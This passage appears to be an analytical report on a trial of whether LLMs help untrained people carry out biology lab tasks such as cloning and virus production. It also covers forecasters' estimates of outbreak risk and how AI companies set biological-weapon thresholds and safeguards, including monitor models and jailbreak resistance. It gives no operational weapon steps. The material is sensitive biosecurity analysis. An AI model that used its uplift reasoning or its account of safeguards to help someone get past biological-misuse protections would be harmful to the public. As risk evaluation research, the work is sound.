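|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | – |
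| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used a correct selection | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both constructs | 12 | 41% |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials and 31 followed a plan that could not have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan, so only about a quarter of the failures clearly arose from the laboratory work itself.

Participants could send samples for sequencing every day and get the results within 24 hours, so anyone with a wrong plan who finished a sample could learn that the plan was wrong, but not why. Hindustan Times describes working out why an experiment failed as an essential skill that a textbook alone can't teach. The models often didn't provide that skill either, at least in this task.

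### How much correct advice might have helped

Among people with a workable plan, the success rate was

12 / 29 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. Under the original coding it would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%, so the reanalysis roughly doubles the estimate of what novices can do with their hands once they know what to do.

Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, followed it and succeeded at the same rate. Then

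60 × 12/29 ≈ 25

people would have finished, or 32% of the LLM arm. In the internet arm 18.4% finished. A gap of that size would have passed the trial's test for significance, so wrong advice alone could have hidden a substantial benefit from AI. But 32% is still far below the 85.5% that the trial's planners had assumed for cloning with an LLM.

The figure of 25 is best treated as an upper estimate, because the people who chose well were probably more able or more careful than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those with a wrong plan would have failed at the bench even with a right one. If they had succeeded half as often as the others, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24% of the arm. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people (95% interval about 26% to 59%).

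The estimate isn't a strict ceiling. The 29 include anyone who found the right plan only in the last week, with little time left to carry it out. Good advice from the start would have given them longer, and it might also have encouraged some of the 17 people who never requested materials. But differences in ability, which have the opposite effect on the estimate, probably matter more than either of these.

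The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller. Ten people in the LLM arm completed cell culture and virus production but not cloning. If correct advice had let 41% of them complete cloning, about eight people in the arm would have finished the core sequence instead of four. That is 10% of the arm, compared with 6.6% of the internet arm, and the difference would still not have been significant. If all ten had succeeded, the total would have been 14, enough for a significant result. These ten had already managed two hard tasks, so their chances were probably better than 41%. The trial's main result therefore depended heavily on how these ten people did at cloning.

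All these counts concern the LLM arm. They help explain why so few people with AI finished, but not why people without AI finished just as often. That would require the same count for the internet arm, though the number of successes there gives a clue. In the LLM arm 29 of 77 people had a workable plan, which is odds of about 0.60. Suppose that AI had given them the same advantage as in the computer-based trial, where the odds ratio was 4.16. The odds in the internet arm would then have been

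0.60 / 4.16 ≈ 0.145

which corresponds to about 13% of the arm, or 10 people. But 14 people in the internet arm made both constructs, and every one of them must have had a workable plan. People without AI evidently planned this task better than the computer-based results would have suggested, and perhaps about as well as people with it.

The LLM arm was ahead until the very end. Hong and colleagues report percentages that correspond to 22 people with LLMs and 18 without who made at least one acceptable construct. Of these, 12 with LLMs and 14 without made both. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

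A wrong selection in a notebook also doesn't prove that a model recommended it. Some participants may have misread good advice, ignored it, or left out information the model needed. But the transcripts suggest that bad advice from the models caused much of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often named the wrong sequences and materials for cloning. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

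### Whether newer models would do better

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The improvement with prompts may matter more to a novice than another rise in test scores. A novice may leave out the one fact the answer depends on, and a model that detects the omission, or answers correctly despite it, makes up for some of what the novice doesn't know.

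They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but comparing answers can't confirm it, because a newer model's answer would have changed the rest of the conversation. The participant might have followed the advice, doubted it, or asked a second model and believed that one instead.

Comparisons of this kind can also make new models look better than they are if researchers test them mainly on questions that old models got wrong. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong, independently of each other. On the questions the older model got wrong, the newer one would score 70% and the older one zero, even though they are equally good overall. A fair test also has to include questions the older model answered correctly, to see whether the newer one gets any of them wrong.

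Seventeen people had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and even perfect advice on the choice of materials would not have helped them. Newer models might also have helped some of them, for instance by interpreting a photograph of a failed result, but only a trial in which people do the work can show how many.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the main obstacle is skill that people acquire only through practice. Olvera points out that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades. Biologists learn much as plumbers or surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to handle small volumes of liquid properly. A beginner who follows the same written procedure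 as an expert may ruin a sample without knowing why, and in an improvised laboratory might not find out for weeks. On this view, AI helps with the written instructions, which were already the easy part, and most of the difficulty remains, at least for now.

SecureBio's scientists reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. Jia and colleagues place these skills on a spectrum from routine work to expert judgement.

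| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier that usually takes years and a mentor to overcome. But they claim that the simplest forms of misuse don't require such judgement, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. In support, they note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

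But most of those people had teachers, so the numbers show that basic skills are common among people who have been taught, which Olvera wouldn't dispute. Jefferson and colleagues used iGEM to make the opposite point, because its student teams relied heavily on senior faculty.

The Active Site trial is better evidence, since nobody taught the participants anything except safety and how to use LLMs. According to Hong and colleagues, the median time to succeed at micropipetting was two days with LLMs and three days without, and those who succeeded needed a median of five and eight attempts, respectively. These times are much closer to SecureBio's estimate than Olvera's account would suggest. The comparison is a little unfair to Olvera, because the participants were measuring a coloured dye, which is far more forgiving than fragile biological material. But more than half of the internet arm also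 succeeded at cell culture, where the material is alive and easy to contaminate.

Olvera reasons that AI makes a large difference if the hard part is finding information, and a much smaller one if it is execution. The cloning task fits neither account perfectly. People had plenty of information and a frontier model to help them use it, yet just over half of those who requested materials started lab work with an unworkable plan. Working out which information applied to the case was difficult, and the models of the time weren't reliable at it. Better models could quickly remove this difficulty, since it has little to do with hands-on skill. But 17 people with a workable plan failed after weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, which is hard to explain if hands-on skill barely matters.

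The remaining disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project would need. If SecureBio is right that the simplest projects need only routine skills, the trial's results for pipetting and cell culture are worrying whatever AI contributed to them. If such projects regularly run into undocumented failures, the need for years of experience is still a barrier. Testing harmless tasks separately can't settle this, and outsiders can't easily check SecureBio's claim because a detailed defence of it would be dangerous to publish. Nelly Mak of SecureBio is an author of both the reanalysis and the article on tacit knowledge. RAND was also involved in the reanalysis, whose central figures are simple counts from notebooks, which limits how much a prior view could influence them.

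### The arithmetic of chained steps

A real project would involve many steps, all of which have to work. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps with a 50% chance of success at each:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person without very substantial resources would find it nearly impossible to complete the whole chain, even if an LLM helped with some of it.

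Small gains at each step multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all seven would rise about 3.6-fold (1.2⁷).

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |

A modest improvement at every step would therefore raise the completion rate by a large proportion, but fewer than 3 people in 100 would finish. Help with only some of the steps does less. If AI raised the success rate to 90% at two of the seven steps and left the others at 50%, 2.5% of people would finish. If only 5% of people succeed at one step, no more than 5% can finish, however easy the other steps become.

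Olvera's calculation allows only one attempt at each step, though, and this matters a great deal. Someone who tries a step three times, with an independent 50% chance each time, succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Over seven steps that gives

0.875⁷ ≈ 0.39

or 39% instead of 0.8%. Real projects fall somewhere in between. Repetition helps only if the person can tell that a step has failed, has the time and materials to repeat it, and failed the first time through bad luck. Someone with the wrong plan will fail just as surely on the third attempt. Advice that corrects a persistent mistake is thus worth far more than the success rate of a single attempt would suggest.

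The calculation also gives everyone the same 50% chance at each step. Suppose instead that one person in ten has a 90% chance at each step and the rest have about 46%, which keeps the average at 50%. Then about 5% of people would complete all seven steps, six times as many as if everyone had the same chance, and nearly all of them would come from the more able tenth. The trial showed a similar pattern on a small scale, with the same people tending to succeed at both cloning and virus production. Olvera's conclusion therefore holds for an average beginner who tries once, but is too strong for an unusually able or persistent one.

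### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories could take over some of the manual work. They use robots to handle liquids and samples, and engineers can build in many of the small judgements that an experienced scientist makes without thinking. Olvera notes that drug companies and well-funded research laboratories already run such systems. But experts have to calibrate them for each new kind of work, so they aren't yet general tools that a novice could simply instruct. Olvera expects them to incorporate more tacit knowledge as they become more common and varied, and sees none of the present difficulties as permanent.

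The cloning figures give a rough idea of what this might change. In the LLM arm, 12 people finished. If a machine had carried out every workable plan participants made without error, 29 would have finished. If participants had received perfect advice but done the lab work themselves, the estimate was about 25. With both perfect advice and error-free lab work, all 60 who requested materials would have finished. Bad plans and unskilled lab work were obstacles of similar size in this task, and removing only one would have left more than half of those 60 without a result.

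Automation would also make laboratory work more like the computer-based tasks on which LLMs already help novices. However, a company that owns the machines can check who is ordering the work and what it involves, which it can't do for someone working alone. Whether automation makes misuse easier would depend partly on how carefully the owners check.

### What the computer-based results predicted

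The laboratory results pointed in the same direction as the computer-based results, although the difference could be due to chance. The computer-based trial was also a good warning about misplaced trust, since participants with LLMs were often wrong even when they said they were completely confident. In the laboratory, 31 of the 60 participants who requested materials were still using an unworkable plan in their last attempt.

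Long-Form Virology was the only computer-based task set on which people with LLMs scored no higher than people without them, which is similar to the laboratory result. The evidence from it is thin, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it's reasonable to suspect that a 13-hour task predicts laboratory work better than a 90-minute question.

The computer-based results poorly predicted the size of the benefit at the bench. The odds ratio was 4.16 in the computer-based trial and between about 0.8 and 1.8 on the bench tasks. Some of this difference is to be expected. For example, if 40% of people without AI chose a workable plan, and 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, 16% would finish. If AI multiplied the odds of choosing a workable plan by 4.16, about 73% would have one and 30% would finish, which is less than double. The actual cloning result was worse, with a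 risk ratio of 0.85, so a lack of bench skill can't account for the whole shortfall.

Test scores were also a poor guide to where AI would help. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on written cloning problems, yet the clearest signs of a benefit were in cell culture. On the DNA-fragment task in the computer-based trial, 77.8% of people with LLMs succeeded. In the laboratory, only 55% of the LLM users who requested materials used the right pieces of DNA. The tasks differed, and participants in the computer-based trial could program, but anyone who had used the first result to predict the second would have been too optimistic.

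Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results partly to benchmark questions being written by experts, and partly to participants who may not have known how to use the models effectively. Both reasons could hold, in which case benchmarks overstate how much an untrained person gains and the trial understates what a practised user could achieve. Righetti adds in METR's post that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial soon after release could miss part of the model's eventual effect.

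Active Site likens the gap between test scores and laboratory success to the one between memorising a driver's manual and being able to drive. The comparison suits pipetting, but in cloning many participants went wrong on the part that can be learned from text. The models often failed on ordinary problems that beginners described, even though they could answer hard questions that experts had prepared.

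### Data that would test the link

Nobody can yet calculate how well test scores predict laboratory success, because that would require a laboratory result for each of several models with different scores. The Active Site trial let participants choose freely among models from three companies, so it produced one result for a mixture of models.

METR's post proposes a regular series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the benchmarks that companies use for each release. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so the cost of a trial is in line with what benchmark developers already spend. He also says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. It is easy to organise, but detecting a difference between two models can require many participants.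 If 70% of people succeed at cell culture with one model and 80% with another, a trial would need about 290 people for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A cheaper approach is to collect better data from each participant. Researchers could ask everyone to write a plan before starting a harmless bench task, have experts score the plans without knowing who had used AI, and then record who succeeds. With both a planning score and a bench result for each person, researchers could see how much a better plan improves the chance of success, and whether AI changes the plan, its execution or both.

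They could also randomly assign some participants to receive a correct plan for the harmless task and no AI. That group's success rate would show how well novices can do the lab work when the plan is correct. The 41% from the reanalysis is only a rough estimate of this, because it comes from participants who made good choices on their own rather than from a randomly chosen group. If most people given a correct plan succeeded, better advice from models would be an early sign that novices were about to do much better in the laboratory. If most failed, scores on planning tests could keep rising for some time with little effect on laboratory success.

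Between trials, researchers could give each new model the questions that novices actually asked, including their gaps and mistakes, and have experts grade the replies. The next trial would then show whether those grades predicted laboratory success better than scores on expert questions did.

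## What forecasters expected and how the result changed their risk estimates

Test scores and expert opinion both poorly predicted what novices achieved in the laboratory. In August 2025, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Before the trial's result was known, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted how many novices would complete the core sequence and estimated the risk of a large outbreak. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the result.

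Predictions made in advance protect against hindsight bias, because people who know that about one novice in 17 completed the core sequence can easily believe they had always expected something similar. In METR's post on the trial, Righetti recommends that other trials collect such predictions too.

### Forecasts for the core sequence

| Who made the forecast | Internet arm | LLM arm | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
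|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

(The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The gaps and ratios here compare medians, so they needn't match what any one respondent expected.)

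Respondents were more clearly wrong about how novices would do with AI than about how they would do without it. If 12% of people could complete the sequence without AI, as forecast, the internet arm's group of 76 would still produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. In the LLM arm, even if the true rate were the superforecasters' 16%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

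The virologists' median forecast was that 30% of untrained people would finish using only the internet. That is odd if tacit knowledge is a high barrier, since virologists are the people who have it. They may have forgotten how much supervision they had when they were learning. The trial's planners were also too optimistic. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies as well, so some of the error may have nothing to do with biology or AI.

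The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, but none of the differences between groups that the institute reports was statistically significant. The virologists' higher forecast for the LLM arm came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.065. When the institute compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the P values were 0.239 for the LLM arm and 0.727 for the internet arm. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so the institute also used bootstrapping. It repeatedly resampled its respondents at random and checked whether the medians stayed in the same order. They did in more than 75% of the draws. The institute calls the order robust, but that seems generous, since the order may have changed in almost a quarter of the draws.

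All the forecasts concern a single trial, so anyone who tends to give low numbers will look skilful if the outcome is low.

### The risk of a large outbreak in 2028

To learn how the trial affected views of the danger itself, the institute also asked for the probability that, in 2028, a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The question is therefore an imprecise way to judge the trial, because the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory hardly depends on what a novice can do with a chatbot.

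The median answer before the result was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. If the 35 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, at least 26 of them would have lowered it only about 0.3% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence of a downward shift.

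The size of the change is not a reliable measure of the trial's effect. The institute notes that one of its charts gives 0.2% where its text gives 0.3%, and says the two figures cover different respondents. A change in the sample can therefore move the median as much as it moved after the trial. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, along with three more months of AI news. Without a comparison group that answered twice but never learned the result, nobody can tell how much of the revision the trial caused. Nor can anyone tell how much the trial contributed to the institute's finding that the estimates moved closer together, since people often move towards a group's opinion once they know it.

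A forecaster could reasonably leave their estimate unchanged. They may have expected the result, or may think that the risk in 2028 depends on the models of 2027 rather than those of 2025. They may also think that the most likely culprits are trained scientists or careless ones, rather than novices.

The institute looked separately at the 15 respondents whose forecasts about the trial had been most accurate across 12 questions. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median risk estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. There isn't much reason to trust this group's risk estimates more than those of the other respondents. The institute says the cut-off of 15 people was arbitrary, and the group's answers on risk varied widely. In 2022 the institute had also run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. According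 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. An outbreak in 2028 is nearer than those risks, but the same problem applies, because someone can accurately predict how novices will perform and still misjudge how many people want to cause an outbreak.

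### How much weight forecasters give the trial

The institute then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with the same design, tasks and number of participants but newer models. They estimated the 2028 risk again for several possible results.

| Success rate in the imagined repeat | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% in the LLM arm, 5% in the internet arm | 0.7% |
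| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in success therefore goes with slightly more than double the risk. The 0.4 percentage point rise in risk means at least 400 more expected deaths in 2028, based on the minimum toll of 100,000.

These medians lie almost on a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

For a success rate of 50% the line gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents gave. The constant 0.2% is the risk that would remain if no novice with AI could complete the sequence, presumably from accidents, states and trained attackers. At a success rate of 5%, the part that varies with the trial is only 0.1 points, a third of the total. At 25% it is 0.5 points out of 0.7. On this reading forecasters give a poor novice performance little weight and a good one a great deal, and a success rate of about 20% would double the risk from 0.3% to 0.6%. (The line describes medians and not any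 person's reasoning. Respondents may also have taken a high success rate as a sign that AI would help trained attackers, so the varying part needn't consist only of attacks by novices.)

Respondents treated the trial as stronger evidence of what novices can do than of how likely a catastrophe is. Most thought that success on the core sequence would be strongly correlated with the ability to recreate an influenza virus over several months. After the actual result, they lowered their forecasts of what novices could do notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. This makes sense, since an outbreak also requires an accident or someone who wants to cause one.

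However, respondents' answers to the hypothetical questions fit badly with their answers about the real trial. At first, their median forecast was that 27% of the LLM arm would succeed, and their median risk estimate was 0.3%. On the straight line, 27% corresponds to a risk of about 0.74%. Learning that 5.2% succeeded should then have cut the estimate by more than half, to about 0.3%. The median estimate actually started at 0.3% and fell by a third.

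The difference probably arises because many people don't connect their risk estimate with their view of novices until a question makes them do it. It may also be partly reasonable, since a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would suggest that AI help was improving very fast, and so might be more alarming than a steady 27%. But this can't easily explain the whole difference, because respondents who expected 27% in 2025 presumably didn't expect newer models to do worse.

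In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

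If respondents had updated as they said they would, the initial estimate in the later survey should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not all the same people, and some may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have stopped believing in the test after a model passed it and nothing terrible followed. Whatever the reason, the predicted rise to 0.7% after a worrying trial may overstate how far opinions would move in practice.

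The two surveys' estimates nearly match on one point. The median expert in the earlier survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the later survey's figure was 1.3% if half of the trial's participants completed the core sequence. The match is surprising because the trial's tasks are simpler than making the virus and the organisers supplied everything. Respondents seem to have treated completing these harmless tasks as nearly equivalent to being able to make the virus.

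The 1.25% estimate also assumed no new safeguards. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts' estimates therefore imply that the risk following a high success rate depends heavily on how companies and governments respond.

### Forecasts for repeat trials

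After learning the 2025 result, respondents gave a median forecast of a 7% success rate for the LLM arm in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, and half of those for 2030 fell between 8% and 15%. The narrow range for 2026 shows that respondents agreed with one another, but it doesn't show how confident each of them was.

These forecasts are cautious. In the original trial, 5.9% of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, counting both those with AI and those without. A forecast of 7% therefore implies almost no benefit from another year of better models.

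The argument that the forecasts are too low rests on how well people have predicted AI test scores. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four measures, while experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Superforecasters, who best predicted the Active Site trial's results, had thus done worse than experts at predicting AI progress, as one would expect if they simply tend to give low numbers.

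More recent forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey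 closed.

But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. However, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" that year, which it did. That rating is the company's judgement of its own model and doesn't measure how many novices succeed in the laboratory.

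But forecasters have overestimated progress in physical technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A bench trial depends on both software and physical work, so neither record shows whether forecasts about one are likely to be too high or too low. Individual forecasters in the tournament were also no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, and a forecast of 7% is close to that prediction.

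The trial itself provides the best reason to think the forecasts are too low. Correct advice on cloning alone would have raised the LLM arm's completion rate to about 10%, according to a rough estimate based on the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes in the cloning advice that arm received. Respondents couldn't have considered this because the reanalysis came out after the surveys. The median forecast for 2030 is therefore only slightly higher than the rate novices might have achieved in 2025 with better advice on one task, and the quarter of respondents who expected 15% or more seem more likely to be right.

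## What evidence AI developers used for their biological thresholds

AI companies had to decide how to release new models before anyone knew how novices would do in the Active Site trial. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps during the trial. Each company's written policy sets thresholds of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The thresholds usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, though Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate their testing on biology.

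| Model | Date | What the company concluded | Main evidence | Bench trial of novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out that it had reached the threshold | Trial of written plans, expert probing, question sets | None listed |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence | Question sets, expert reviews | None listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Reached an early-warning level, more study needed | Question sets, expert probing | None listed |
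| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below the threshold | Similar tests, plus early results of the Active Site trial | Yes, with an older model |

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. A model at this threshold needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections. Under these protections, separate language models monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful biological information, and tighter security makes the model's weights harder to steal.

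Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model is safely below a threshold, because a model that does badly on it lacks something an attacker would need. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve human trials, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

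In the human trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times. The result was below that limit, but the company judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached its biological threshold.

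That was sensible with so few people. The card gives a range of plus or minus 13 points around the scores of both the control group and the Opus group. If these are standard deviations among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well past the limit.

Anthropic also said that a model would create significant additional risk if it raised scores to 5 times the control group's, or gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8. But the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. On that reading, the trial could have shown that Claude Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that the model had reached the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical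 failure.

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte tried to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4 and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but the model did poorly in other important parts. Anthropic listed no laboratory trial among its evidence, and wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered or how uplift in a test would translate to the real world.

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were needed, partly to gain practice with them. Their activation is therefore weak evidence that the new stage had begun. But the tests did influence which models got the safeguards, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without them.

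Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned how well tests like these supported the decision, because models quickly reach top scores on the benchmarks and nobody knows how closely those scores reflect real danger. But Anthropic had at least tested people, and its trial was the only one that Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed for seven leading developers in July 2025.

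### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI announced its concern before any of its models had reached the threshold. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a model at that level as one that could give meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training" and enable them to create biological or chemical threats. The company said it was investing in laboratory uplift studies as further research and putting safeguards in place in the meantime.

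A month later, OpenAI applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had been on the verge of the threshold, and that several small improvements could carry a model across it even if none looked important by itself. This argument is reasonable, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a large jump. But it depends on knowing how close the earlier models were to the threshold, and OpenAI had judged that by the same kinds of indirect test.

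The results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored higher than the other models but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio also gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5, but this comparison favours ChatGPT agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically got wrong.

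Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. Their assessments were OpenAI's best human evidence for its threshold about novices, but they thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought that beginners would still lack practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

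OpenAI's list of biological evaluations includes no bench trial, not even the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, for which it had supplied the models. Boaz Barak of OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but he defended the company's decision because he thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

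OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence when it rated GPT-5 a few weeks later. When a company rates one model after another on this basis, the rating determines which safeguards each model gets. It is much less useful as a sign of whether novices' real ability has risen, because the rating would be the same either way.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defines a threshold called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific procedures, making that person substantially more able to cause mass casualties than someone without generative AI. "Low-resourced" presumably describes means as well as training, so the group could include a skilled biologist with little money.

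Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* also sets a lower alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach the full level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached this alert threshold in August 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had enough knowledge to help with some stages of some scenarios, but said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the full level. It released the model with extra safeguards. Its evidence came from multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that specialists assessed, and expert attempts to extract dangerous help. The company described the knowledge in the multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

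Three months later, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the full level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench and about the same on the VCT.

A model with better scores received a lower rating partly because Google DeepMind had changed its threshold. The new threshold covered help to "low to medium resourced actors" that would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company said this matched real-world harm better than a focus on ability alone. That may be right, since knowledge that makes an attack possible matters more than knowledge that saves an attacker an afternoon. But the company kept the details of its threat scenarios confidential to prevent misuse, so outsiders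 can't tell how much of the change in rating came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

Gemini 3 Pro's assessment is also the only one of the four that cited a trial of novices doing laboratory work. Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from Panoplia Laboratories, later renamed Active Site, three months before the paper was public. It acknowledged that the participants had used an earlier Gemini model, and it treated the results as one useful signal among several. The trial had so little statistical power that its results justified little more weight than that. The other evidence was consistent with the trial results. Specialists found that Gemini 3 Pro offered little beyond what was already on the web.

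*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* has since added "Tracked Capability Levels", which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

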